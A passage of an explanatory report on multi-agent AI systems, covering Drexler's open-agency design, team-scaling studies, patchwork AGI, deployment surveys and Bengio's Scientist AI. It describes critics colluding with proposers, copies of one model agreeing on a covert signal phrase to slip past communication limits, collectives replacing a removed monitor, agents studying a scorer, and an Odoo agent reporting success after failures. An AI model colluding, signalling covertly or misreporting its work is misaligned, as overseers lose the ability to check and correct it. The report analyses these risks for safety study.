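Drexler responds in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the structure can be trustworthy even if no single component is. He expects three features to disrupt collusion. Components have adversarial roles, so a critic rewarded for finding flaws loses reward by covering for a proposer. They are trained differently, so they are less likely to all share a hidden tendency. Their communication is limited, so a proposer and a critic have few chances to make a deal.

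This is a sensible way to use systems that nobody fully trusts, and auditors have long worked on similar principles. It still requires critics that understand the plans. The proposers may do most of the difficult thinking, and a plan could contain a flaw that no critic can find. Limiting communication may also lead a critic to misunderstand the plan, because it can't question the proposer.

Criticism can even make a decision worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of models that estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from peers suppressed a minority view that was correct. In the other, later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that adding a critic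 doesn't guarantee a useful check.

Someone must also check the combined result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. In the factory example, each purchase could fit its own budget, but together they could give the orchestrator far more land than the factory needed.

### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

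Dividing work among agents helps most when the parts are independent. Suppose a literature search covers 30 journals and each takes ten minutes. One agent needs five hours, while ten agents need half an hour plus the time to combine their findings. If one agent overlooks an article, the others' results are still useful.

Now suppose a programmer needs 30 changes to a program, each of which depends on the one before. The first changes how the program stores dates, the second changes a function that reads those dates, and the third changes a report that uses the function. Ten agents can't work at the same time, so the job still takes five hours. If a different agent makes each change and 2% of handovers lose a crucial detail, the chance that all 29 handovers succeed is 0.98²⁹, or about 56%. A single agent avoids the handovers, though it may run out of room to remember the earlier changes.

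Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product for the first kind of task. A lead agent plans the research, typically starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. Each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. On the company's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One test question was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

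The lead agent delegated poorly at first. When it gave subagents short instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions.

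By Anthropic's figures, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic did not report letting Opus 4 use as many tokens as the team, so the 90.2% figure combines the benefit of dividing the work with the benefit of doing more of it.

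### Dividing work on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget, tools and prompts. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The teams came in four forms:

- In an independent team, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.
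- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let agents talk to each other.

The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst forms of team.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
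| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis was easy to divide among agents. A centralised team could assign regulation and news to one agent, company filings to a second and business operations to a third. Dividing the work went badly in PlanCraft, where a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs were redundant, and used its budget on messages instead of reasoning.

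Kim and colleagues offer only weak evidence that teams do worse at programming, though Anthropic also found that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel. Kim and colleagues had each combination of model and team attempt only 20 of the repairs, which left a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way on each score. Each SWE-bench task is also a separate repair, not a chain of 30 dependent changes.

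With equal computing budgets, the best form of team improved web research by only 9.2%, compared with Anthropic's 90.2%. The tests and models differ, but the gap suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from using more computation. But a single agent's context window fills up, so dividing the work among a team may be the only practical way to use more computation on one question.

Across all six tests, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6%, centralised teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. The poor result for independent teams supports Drexler's emphasis on checking. But the teams that communicated needed between 26 and 44 turns of reasoning on average, compared with about seven for a single agent.

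An open agency needs several proposers, critics and monitors, so coordination overhead could grow quickly. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. In experiments on application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Drexler's limits on communication would reduce some of this overhead, as well as the opportunities for collusion.

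Kim and colleagues also suggest that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tends to make performance worse. The table has exceptions. In office tasks, for example, decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9%. The effect of adding agents to a strong baseline also became statistically uncertain when the researchers allowed for having only six tests. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many current tasks, and customers will use teams for tasks that single agents still usually fail.

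### What the experiments mean for the orchestrator

Decentralised teams did slightly better on average than centralised ones, so some tasks don't need an orchestrator. The orchestrator also didn't need to be the most capable member of a team. In web research, centralised teams with strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%.

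This counts against the idea that the orchestrator must contain most of the system's intelligence. However, the trials averaged only about 4,800 tokens, and Ngo was worried about plans that run for years. An orchestrator that knows little about the world can coordinate a short web search, but that is poor evidence that it could coordinate building a factory.

His prediction about interfaces has held up less well so far. The agents in these experiments exchanged ordinary language, which people can read, and training had not replaced it with a private code. Kim and colleagues note that reading and writing text takes time and money, and that future models might share their internal activations (the numbers they compute while processing text) directly. If that made teams much cheaper to run, developers would have to choose between efficiency and messages that a monitor can read. Drexler's open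 agency depends on readable plans, so Ngo's argument about performance could still prove decisive here.

Poor organisation also causes many failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's input or stopping too early. The types fall into three groups: faulty system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, their collection contains 1,642 records of agent teams at work, from seven software frameworks.

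*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, from a version based on just over 200 records. According to *Maat* (2026), the latest revision has different percentages, so these are only a rough guide. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not fix every type of failure.

A team whose members ignore each other and repeat finished work is hardly acting as one agent. But customers will pay for better coordination, so developers have good reason to fix these failures. A team that keeps a consistent plan and replaces failed members will be more useful, but also better able to pursue a harmful goal if it acquires one.

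### Copies of one model

Anthropic's research system used two models from one family, and most of Kim and colleagues' teams also used models from a single family. A developer that has already paid for a general model has an obvious reason to use it in every role. The copies can have different instructions and tools, but they all share whatever tendencies training gave the model.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) count the similarity between copies of a single base model as an advantage for coordination, because they expect the copies to have fewer conflicting aims. But Drexler wants critics and monitors to be in conflict with the components they check, and the same similarity makes copies worse at that job.

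Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of harmful plans, and half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three will miss the 5% of harmful plans that fall into that blind spot, and so will ten more critics with the same blind spot. The earlier comparison of AI reviewers gives reason to take shared blind spots seriously, because pairs of AIs made the same criticism far more often than pairs of humans did.

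Copies of the same system can share mistakes without colluding, but they could also collude more easily than unrelated systems, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Two copies might choose the same harmless-looking phrase as a signal without exchanging a message to agree on it, so limits on communication would not prevent them from doing this.

Developers can make a critic somewhat different from the proposer without buying another model, by giving it different information, rewarding it for finding flaws and training it further on past failures. Nobody knows how far such training would remove the tendencies the two share. A critic from another company would probably be more independent, although companies train on much of the same text. A firm that sells its own model may also not want to depend on a rival's.

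Diversity can also reduce performance. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The loss in centralised teams suggests why a developer who can afford the best model everywhere might use it, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer combined equally strong models from different companies.

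Drexler's requirement therefore conflicts with the cheapest way to build his system. An open agency made of copies would still benefit from budgets, separate permissions and human decisions, because those limits don't depend on the copies disagreeing. But its critics and monitors would give much less protection than the same number of independent ones.

### General ability from many agents

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. No single agent would have general ability. An agent that couldn't do a task would pass it to another with the right skill or tool, and the network as a whole could do nearly anything.

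Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them with code, and then writes the summary itself. They say that the team has an ability that none of its members has. This is true when the agents have different tools, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments a single agent with all the tools already completed about a third of the financial tasks, and dividing the work made success much more common.

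They also make an economic argument, expecting running costs to create demand for cheaper specialised agents and for systems that direct each task to the right one. Shared technical standards would increase the number of connections between agents and tools. The network of agents might then gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might also do so without an orchestrator, if agents can find each other and buy skills directly.

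The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the collection as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work. In that case, people's involvement in the process would not mean that they controlled it.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a precedent, and in both models general intelligence is a property of a collection of systems. The models differ mainly in who arranges the parts. Drexler's open agency is a design in which people set goals, choose between plans and assign limited jobs. A patchwork can form without a designer, from agents with different owners and interests. Drexler's model gives people reasons to expect control, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody may notice the collection has become generally capable.

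Both sides see a safety advantage in dividing work among agents. Messages and payments between agents leave records outside any model, so Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. They propose measures such as linking every agent's identity to a legal owner and automatically slowing or stopping trading when activity becomes abnormal.

The patchwork is a hypothesis, and later progress has weakened one reason to expect it. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. By 2026, METR's estimates for the best systems far exceeded three hours, so a single agent could do much more before needing help. Separate ownership may also keep a patchwork from forming. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) lists failures specific to agents that serve different people or hold private information,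 such as never discovering that another agent has the necessary skill.

### Signs of a single agent

Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many subjects. They would also track how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether a stable group of agents starts to exchange unusually large amounts of information. Sudden jumps in problem-solving would be more worrying if the network were also gathering resources.

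Most of these signs indicate collective ability, which is different from a common goal. A stock market combines the knowledge of millions of people, but nobody can predict prices by treating the market as having a goal. Treating a company that way is more useful for predicting what it will do. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. To apply this test to a collection of services, investigators could compare predictions based on one common goal with predictions based on each service's assignment.

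The following observations would help, provided that investigators ruled out simpler explanations.

| Observation | Simpler explanation | Stronger evidence of a common goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue the same unassigned subgoal | Their tasks reward the same thing | Some agents sacrifice their own results to help the others |
| A small group exchanges most of the messages | Its members do related work | The group persists across unrelated projects |
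| Critics approve nearly every plan | The plans are good, or the critics share a blind spot | Critics report planted flaws less often when they know that an ally wrote the plan |
| The collection gathers money or computers | Its current project needs them | It keeps gathering them when no project does |
| A new component replaces one that stopped | The operator's software restarts failed jobs | The collection replaces a monitor after operators remove its permission to do so |

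The agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate the first row, because the evaluation gave each of them its own reason to study the scorer.

Giving a system unrelated tasks can reveal a lasting goal, whether the system is a single model or a collection of components. For example, operators could cancel a project and reassign its components. In a working open agency, the planners would respond to the new prompts and the other components would start their new assignments. If components with different new assignments hid the old project's files, diverted money to it or misreported its costs, an observer could predict their behaviour better from a common goal than from any of the operators' instructions.

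## What developers build and what customers run

By 2026 companies had deployed enough agents for researchers to compare these arguments with practice. What developers say they are aiming for can differ from what they sell, and from what customers do with it. A company can aim for a machine that does most valuable work, sell an agent that can operate most office software, and find that its customers use the agent to fix one bug at a time.

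### What developers say they want

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition includes breadth of ability and freedom to act, two of the three properties discussed at the start. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a target of building one such system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

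Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his version in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and can use every tool available to a person working at a computer. Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it would work on it independently, as a capable employee would, and ask questions when it needed to.

In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the company wanted to turn Gemini into a universal assistant that plans and acts for its user on any device. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would offer everyone a "personal superintelligence" that knows them well and helps them with their own goals. He contrasted Meta with companies that want to automate all valuable work.

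All four companies want their systems to have general ability and to act. They say much less about whether a system's goal should end. The employee Amodei imagines gets tasks that finish. An automated researcher could study one question within a budget or pursue progress in AI indefinitely, and a target date doesn't settle which. Meta's assistant comes closest to having an endless goal, since a person's aims last a lifetime, though the person can change them at any time.

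Such statements also help companies recruit researchers and raise money, and a grand aim helps more than a modest one. They are fair evidence of what the companies would like to build, but weaker evidence of what they will sell.

### From autocomplete to agents

Developers have moved further from tools to agents in programming than in any other field. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, so it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers could ask it for a whole function and paste it in. By 2024 some code editors could change several files and run commands.

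In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, and OpenAI reused the name Codex for a similar agent. Users could now describe a whole task and leave the agent to carry it out. That September OpenAI claimed that its model had worked for more than seven hours at a stretch in its own trials.

With each of these products, people reviewed less of the work as it was being done, though every job still ended. Copilot's users approved lines of code, while someone using an agent may look only at the finished change.

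OpenAI has twice built specialised coding models and then returned to using a general model for coding, much as the general model o3 overtook the specialised o1-ioi in programming contests. Copilot originally ran on the first Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code. OpenAI withdrew that model in March 2023 and told users to switch to the general model behind ChatGPT. In 2025 it went back to separate coding models, including GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for long programming jobs. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, combined the coding skill of those models with the general model's wider knowledge. A month later, OpenAI built the same coding skill into its main model, GPT-5.4.

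OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent each ChatGPT question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The company said it planned to merge the two models. In December 2025 it instead stopped automatic routing for people on its free and cheapest plans, who then got the fast model unless they chose the other. The models were still separate then, presumably because the fast one cost less to run.

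### A coding agent in the back office

Programmers soon found other uses for coding agents. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, mention tax returns, written content and personal notes, and note that Anthropic renamed its Claude Code developer kit the Agent SDK. They explain these uses by the fact that office work happens in software. Other agents need a tool built for each action, such as "read balance" or "transfer funds", but an agent that writes and runs its own programs can operate almost any software without such tools.

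To find out how far this goes, Ivanov and colleagues set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage orders, stock, purchasing and staff. They gave an agent a command line, a login to the database and simple examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual. The agent ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, two customers wanted 40 and 30 office chairs, with different deadlines and budgets. The agent had to allocate stock and order production at the lowest cost while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program compared the company's database with the correct result.

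On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent running on Claude reliably scored above 80%. Scores fell as the tasks involved more decisions and constraints. The agent's plans first became too expensive, though still workable, and in the hardest tasks they no longer met the constraints.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with programming skill. One task allowed the agent to buy only from American suppliers. The supplier records had a field for the country, but the agent wrote a program that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names. In another task it had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It decided that the boards must be in a fridge, found no fridge in the records and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. It also split up an employee's holiday although the rules required consecutive days.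 It reported success after nearly all of these failures.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the false reports to uneven feedback. A faulty program produces an error message, but Odoo accepts an order to the wrong supplier without one. Training on code may therefore have taught the models to treat a job as done once the program runs. The test had only 20 scenarios. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though Odoo would still not show them an error when they made a bad purchase.

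The rule limiting the agent to American suppliers existed only as a sentence in its instructions. If the company had blocked foreign suppliers in the software, the agent's shortcut would have produced an error instead of an illegitimate order. A general coding agent can start a new job with very little preparation, but the company then has to build the limits that a purpose-made purchasing tool would already have.

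### The models inside deployed agents

Nearly all of the best-known agents on the market run on general models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 were platforms for automating business processes. Almost all of them relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

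However, the researchers included only agents that can do general-purpose work and left out products that only write code or analyse legal documents. The Index therefore can't show how common narrow agents are, but it supports Barnett's prediction that a handful of base models would underlie most services, at least for the general agents that companies sell to the public. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and letters to developers and did not test how the products behave. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety.

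Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, including single-purpose agents, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or on trial with real users. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the best that Anthropic and OpenAI then sold. Fourteen used a model without training it further. The teams said the cost of running a top model was negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved.

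Running costs mostly explain the exceptions. One team with a heavy workload fine-tuned an open model to maintain infrastructure and ran it on chips its company already owned. Three of the four teams whose agents had to answer within a fixed time had given a model further training.

The interviews also revealed a cost of specialising that the earlier formulas left out. When a supplier replaces the base model, a team that fine-tuned the old one must pay to train again, so it pays *a*, the cost of adapting a general model, repeatedly. Prompts can also become tied to one model's behaviour, and some teams kept an old model running because its successor broke their agent.

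### How far an agent goes before a person steps in

These broad models mostly did tightly limited jobs. Pan and colleagues asked people how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 who answered, 68% said ten or fewer, including 47% who said fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatments. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not the order or the aim, so the system as a whole is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

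Developers imposed these limits on purpose, because they found reliability the hardest thing to achieve. Some gave an agent permission to read a live system but not to change it. Others released an agent to their own employees first, since a mistake inside the company does less damage and somebody can catch it sooner.

The developers were also under less time pressure than the argument from Amdahl's law might suggest. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about delays could tolerate waiting minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 teams could run their agents in the background. Teams said that agents which took minutes were still ten times faster than people. If a job takes a person 50 minutes and an agent five, and somebody then spends five minutes checking the result, the job still gets done five times as fast. The firm gives up some speed by keeping the check, but it has already gained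 more than it hoped for from the agent. The pressure would grow if a competitor dropped the check and customers cared about the difference in speed.

Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and through events for agent builders, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. They also looked for systems that had reached users, so their sample leaves out teams whose agents failed earlier. Steps also vary in how much they do, since one step can run a program that changes a thousand files.

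They think human checks may last as a deliberate design principle. This is possible, but the developers' own explanation suggests the checks are less permanent. If teams limit an agent to 10 steps because it is unreliable, they have a reason to allow 50 once it becomes more reliable.

### What agents can reach

An agent can affect only what its tools connect it to. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP *server* is a small program that gives agents access to something outside the model, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. Each function the server offers is an MCP *tool*. A calendar server might have one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them.

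In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute catalogued 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each tool by whether it reads data, analyses it or changes something, and each server by purpose. A narrow-purpose server gives access to a restricted environment, such as one company's service, while a general-purpose server gives access to an unrestricted one, such as the web or a whole computer.

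| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Developers have published six narrow tools for every general one, but general tools account for nearly half of the downloads. The number of published tools of each kind is therefore a poor guide to what people use.

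Downloads are also an imperfect guide. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that a person or program installed a server, not that an agent used it. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual computer for each job may install the same server every time, while a company's use of a connector built into a chatbot isn't counted at all. Software tools make up 90% of downloads, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

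Over the 16 months, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed at about 21%. Browser and computer controls drove much of the growth, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that can act.

The rise in general-purpose tools depends on a label that people apply inconsistently. Six experts each labelled 100 servers and agreed with Claude 72% of the time. That sounds respectable, but if most servers belong to one class, labellers will often agree by luck. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

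kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For example, if chance would give 60% agreement, 72% agreement gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.3. Stein reports a kappa of 0.3 for the general-purpose label and 0.7 for the distinction between reading, analysing and changing. The shift towards tools that act is therefore fairly reliable as a description of downloads. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is much less reliable, because experts often disagree about which tools are general-purpose.

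If the rise is real, tools are limiting agents less. An agent whose only tool issues refunds can't email the customer list, but one with a browser can do most of what the logged-in user could. People can still use a general tool for a small job. For example, a programmer might install a browser-control tool just to check that one button works.

Stein's data also fit Drexler's idea of services that develop other services. The share of new MCP servers with traces of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The traces don't show how much of the work AI did, but agents are evidently helping to make tools for other agents.

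Companies are doing something similar with ordinary software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. In these cases a general model makes specialised programs cheap enough for a firm to have its own, rather than replacing them.

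### Are the limits loosening?

A product's internal records are better evidence of use than downloads, but usually only the company that sells the product has them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, before becoming somewhat shorter after mid-January.

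The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were allowing more autonomy for reasons besides better models, such as growing trust and more ambitious projects. However, the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so a different mix of users may have hidden or exaggerated changes in how people used the product.

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. All had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, in which case the figures overstate how much experience changes a person's habits.

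The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In Drexler's terms, this is a move from participation to monitoring. The interruptions are evidence that some people were watching, but we can't tell from them whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

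Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving each step takes longest and mistakes may be hardest to spot. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see what happened to the work afterwards. Because the sample consists of single actions, one long programming job counts for more than many short jobs of other kinds.

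A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100. Instructions from people who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices.

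Data analysis and writing together grew from about 10% of those sessions to 20% in seven months, so a product sold for programming was becoming a general one in practice. The work was still a series of bounded jobs, in which a person chose a task, Claude did it, and the person chose the next. But Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Those are the sessions where human approval is most likely to have disappeared.

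All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits if the public believes its users are productive and careful. The finding that approval declines with experience is less flattering than the rest, and it agrees with independent work by He and colleagues, who found a growing share of unreviewed code at the company they studied.

In McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Across organisations of all sizes, 47% of respondents reported scaling chatbots throughout the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The survey also did not measure how long the agents work or who approves their actions,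 so the growth reported at large firms could consist entirely of agents that do short tasks and need human approval to act.

Customers also give the models less freedom than the models could handle, according to Anthropic. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is the time Claude spends working. Still, with a median turn of 45 seconds, few users can be asking for anything close to the model's limit.

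The surveys and usage records fit the description of a general model in a bounded job. Limits on how freely the model can act are loosening, most clearly among heavy users and in software, but the typical job has stayed short.

### Jobs that never finish

None of these studies measured whether an agent's goal ends. Staufer and colleagues required products in their Index to be able to pursue a high-level objective, giving "make money" as an example. In practice, they accepted an agent that could turn a general request into at least three actions without step-by-step instructions. A product can meet that standard even if people only ever give it goals that end.

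Anthropic's list of the most autonomous kinds of action is more informative. It includes routinely checking that a computer system is working, watching email for urgent business messages, and trading cryptocurrency for profit. None of these jobs has a natural end. Like the thermostat, agents doing the first two can do very little. The trading agent is closer to the hypothetical agent that maximises profit for ever, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Such an agent is limited mainly by the money in its account and what else its tools can reach. Stein counted 1,578 public MCP servers with payment tools in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025.

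An operator can run such a job by having ordinary software start the model every few minutes, give it the same instruction and then stop it. Each run might take five steps and last 30 seconds. In a survey that counts steps or minutes per run, this agent would look as bounded as one that corrects a spelling mistake, although its job continues until somebody cancels it.

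## Whether developers could choose to stay with bounded tools

Most of the pressures described so far act on companies that sell AI. A non-profit or a government can fund something else, and several people have proposed systems or laws that would keep powerful AI from becoming a general autonomous agent. The most developed of these systems is Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, is developing it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, launched the non-profit in June 2025. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he thinks people can have the rewards of AI without building agents.

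### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They want to keep the intelligence, severely limit the affordances and eliminate the preferences. By their definition, a program that only estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no preference, but it would have one if its developer artificially counted cats twice as heavily as dogs.

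Their design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain a set of observations, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. The method is Bayesian, which means that it spreads belief over all the plausible theories instead of choosing one:

1. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect.
2. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and by how simple it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.
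3. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions according to those weights.

Suppose two equally simple theories fit the results of a drug trial equally well. One predicts no liver damage, and the other predicts damage in 20% of patients. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on the first theory and predict that the drug is safe. Scientist AI should report a risk of 10%.

No computer could list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

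The design partly answers Yudkowsky's old complaint that a tool must choose its explanations for their effect on the user. Once the data and the initial weights are fixed, each question has a single correct probability, so the system cannot pick a more persuasive one. A forecast can still change what it describes, as when a prediction about an election affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would deal with this by asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence.

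They also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer. To prevent this, they would have a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm each question or answer might cause, and withhold any answer whose risk was above a set limit. They don't think technical measures would be enough without laws and treaties.

### The safety case and its limits

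In July 2026 LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument that this kind of predictor is unlikely to acquire hidden goals. The argument relies on two features of the training, the first of which is how the developers would prepare the data. If someone writes online that an AI should resist being switched off, the developers would record only that this person made the claim. The predictor then has to explain why a person would write such a thing, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write it.

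The second feature is that nothing in training depends on what happens after people see the predictions. Developers could not reward the predictor for pleasing a user or select the version whose forecasts led to the best results. The predictor could still forecast the effects of an action, but training would not reward it for bringing about one effect rather than another.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

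probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

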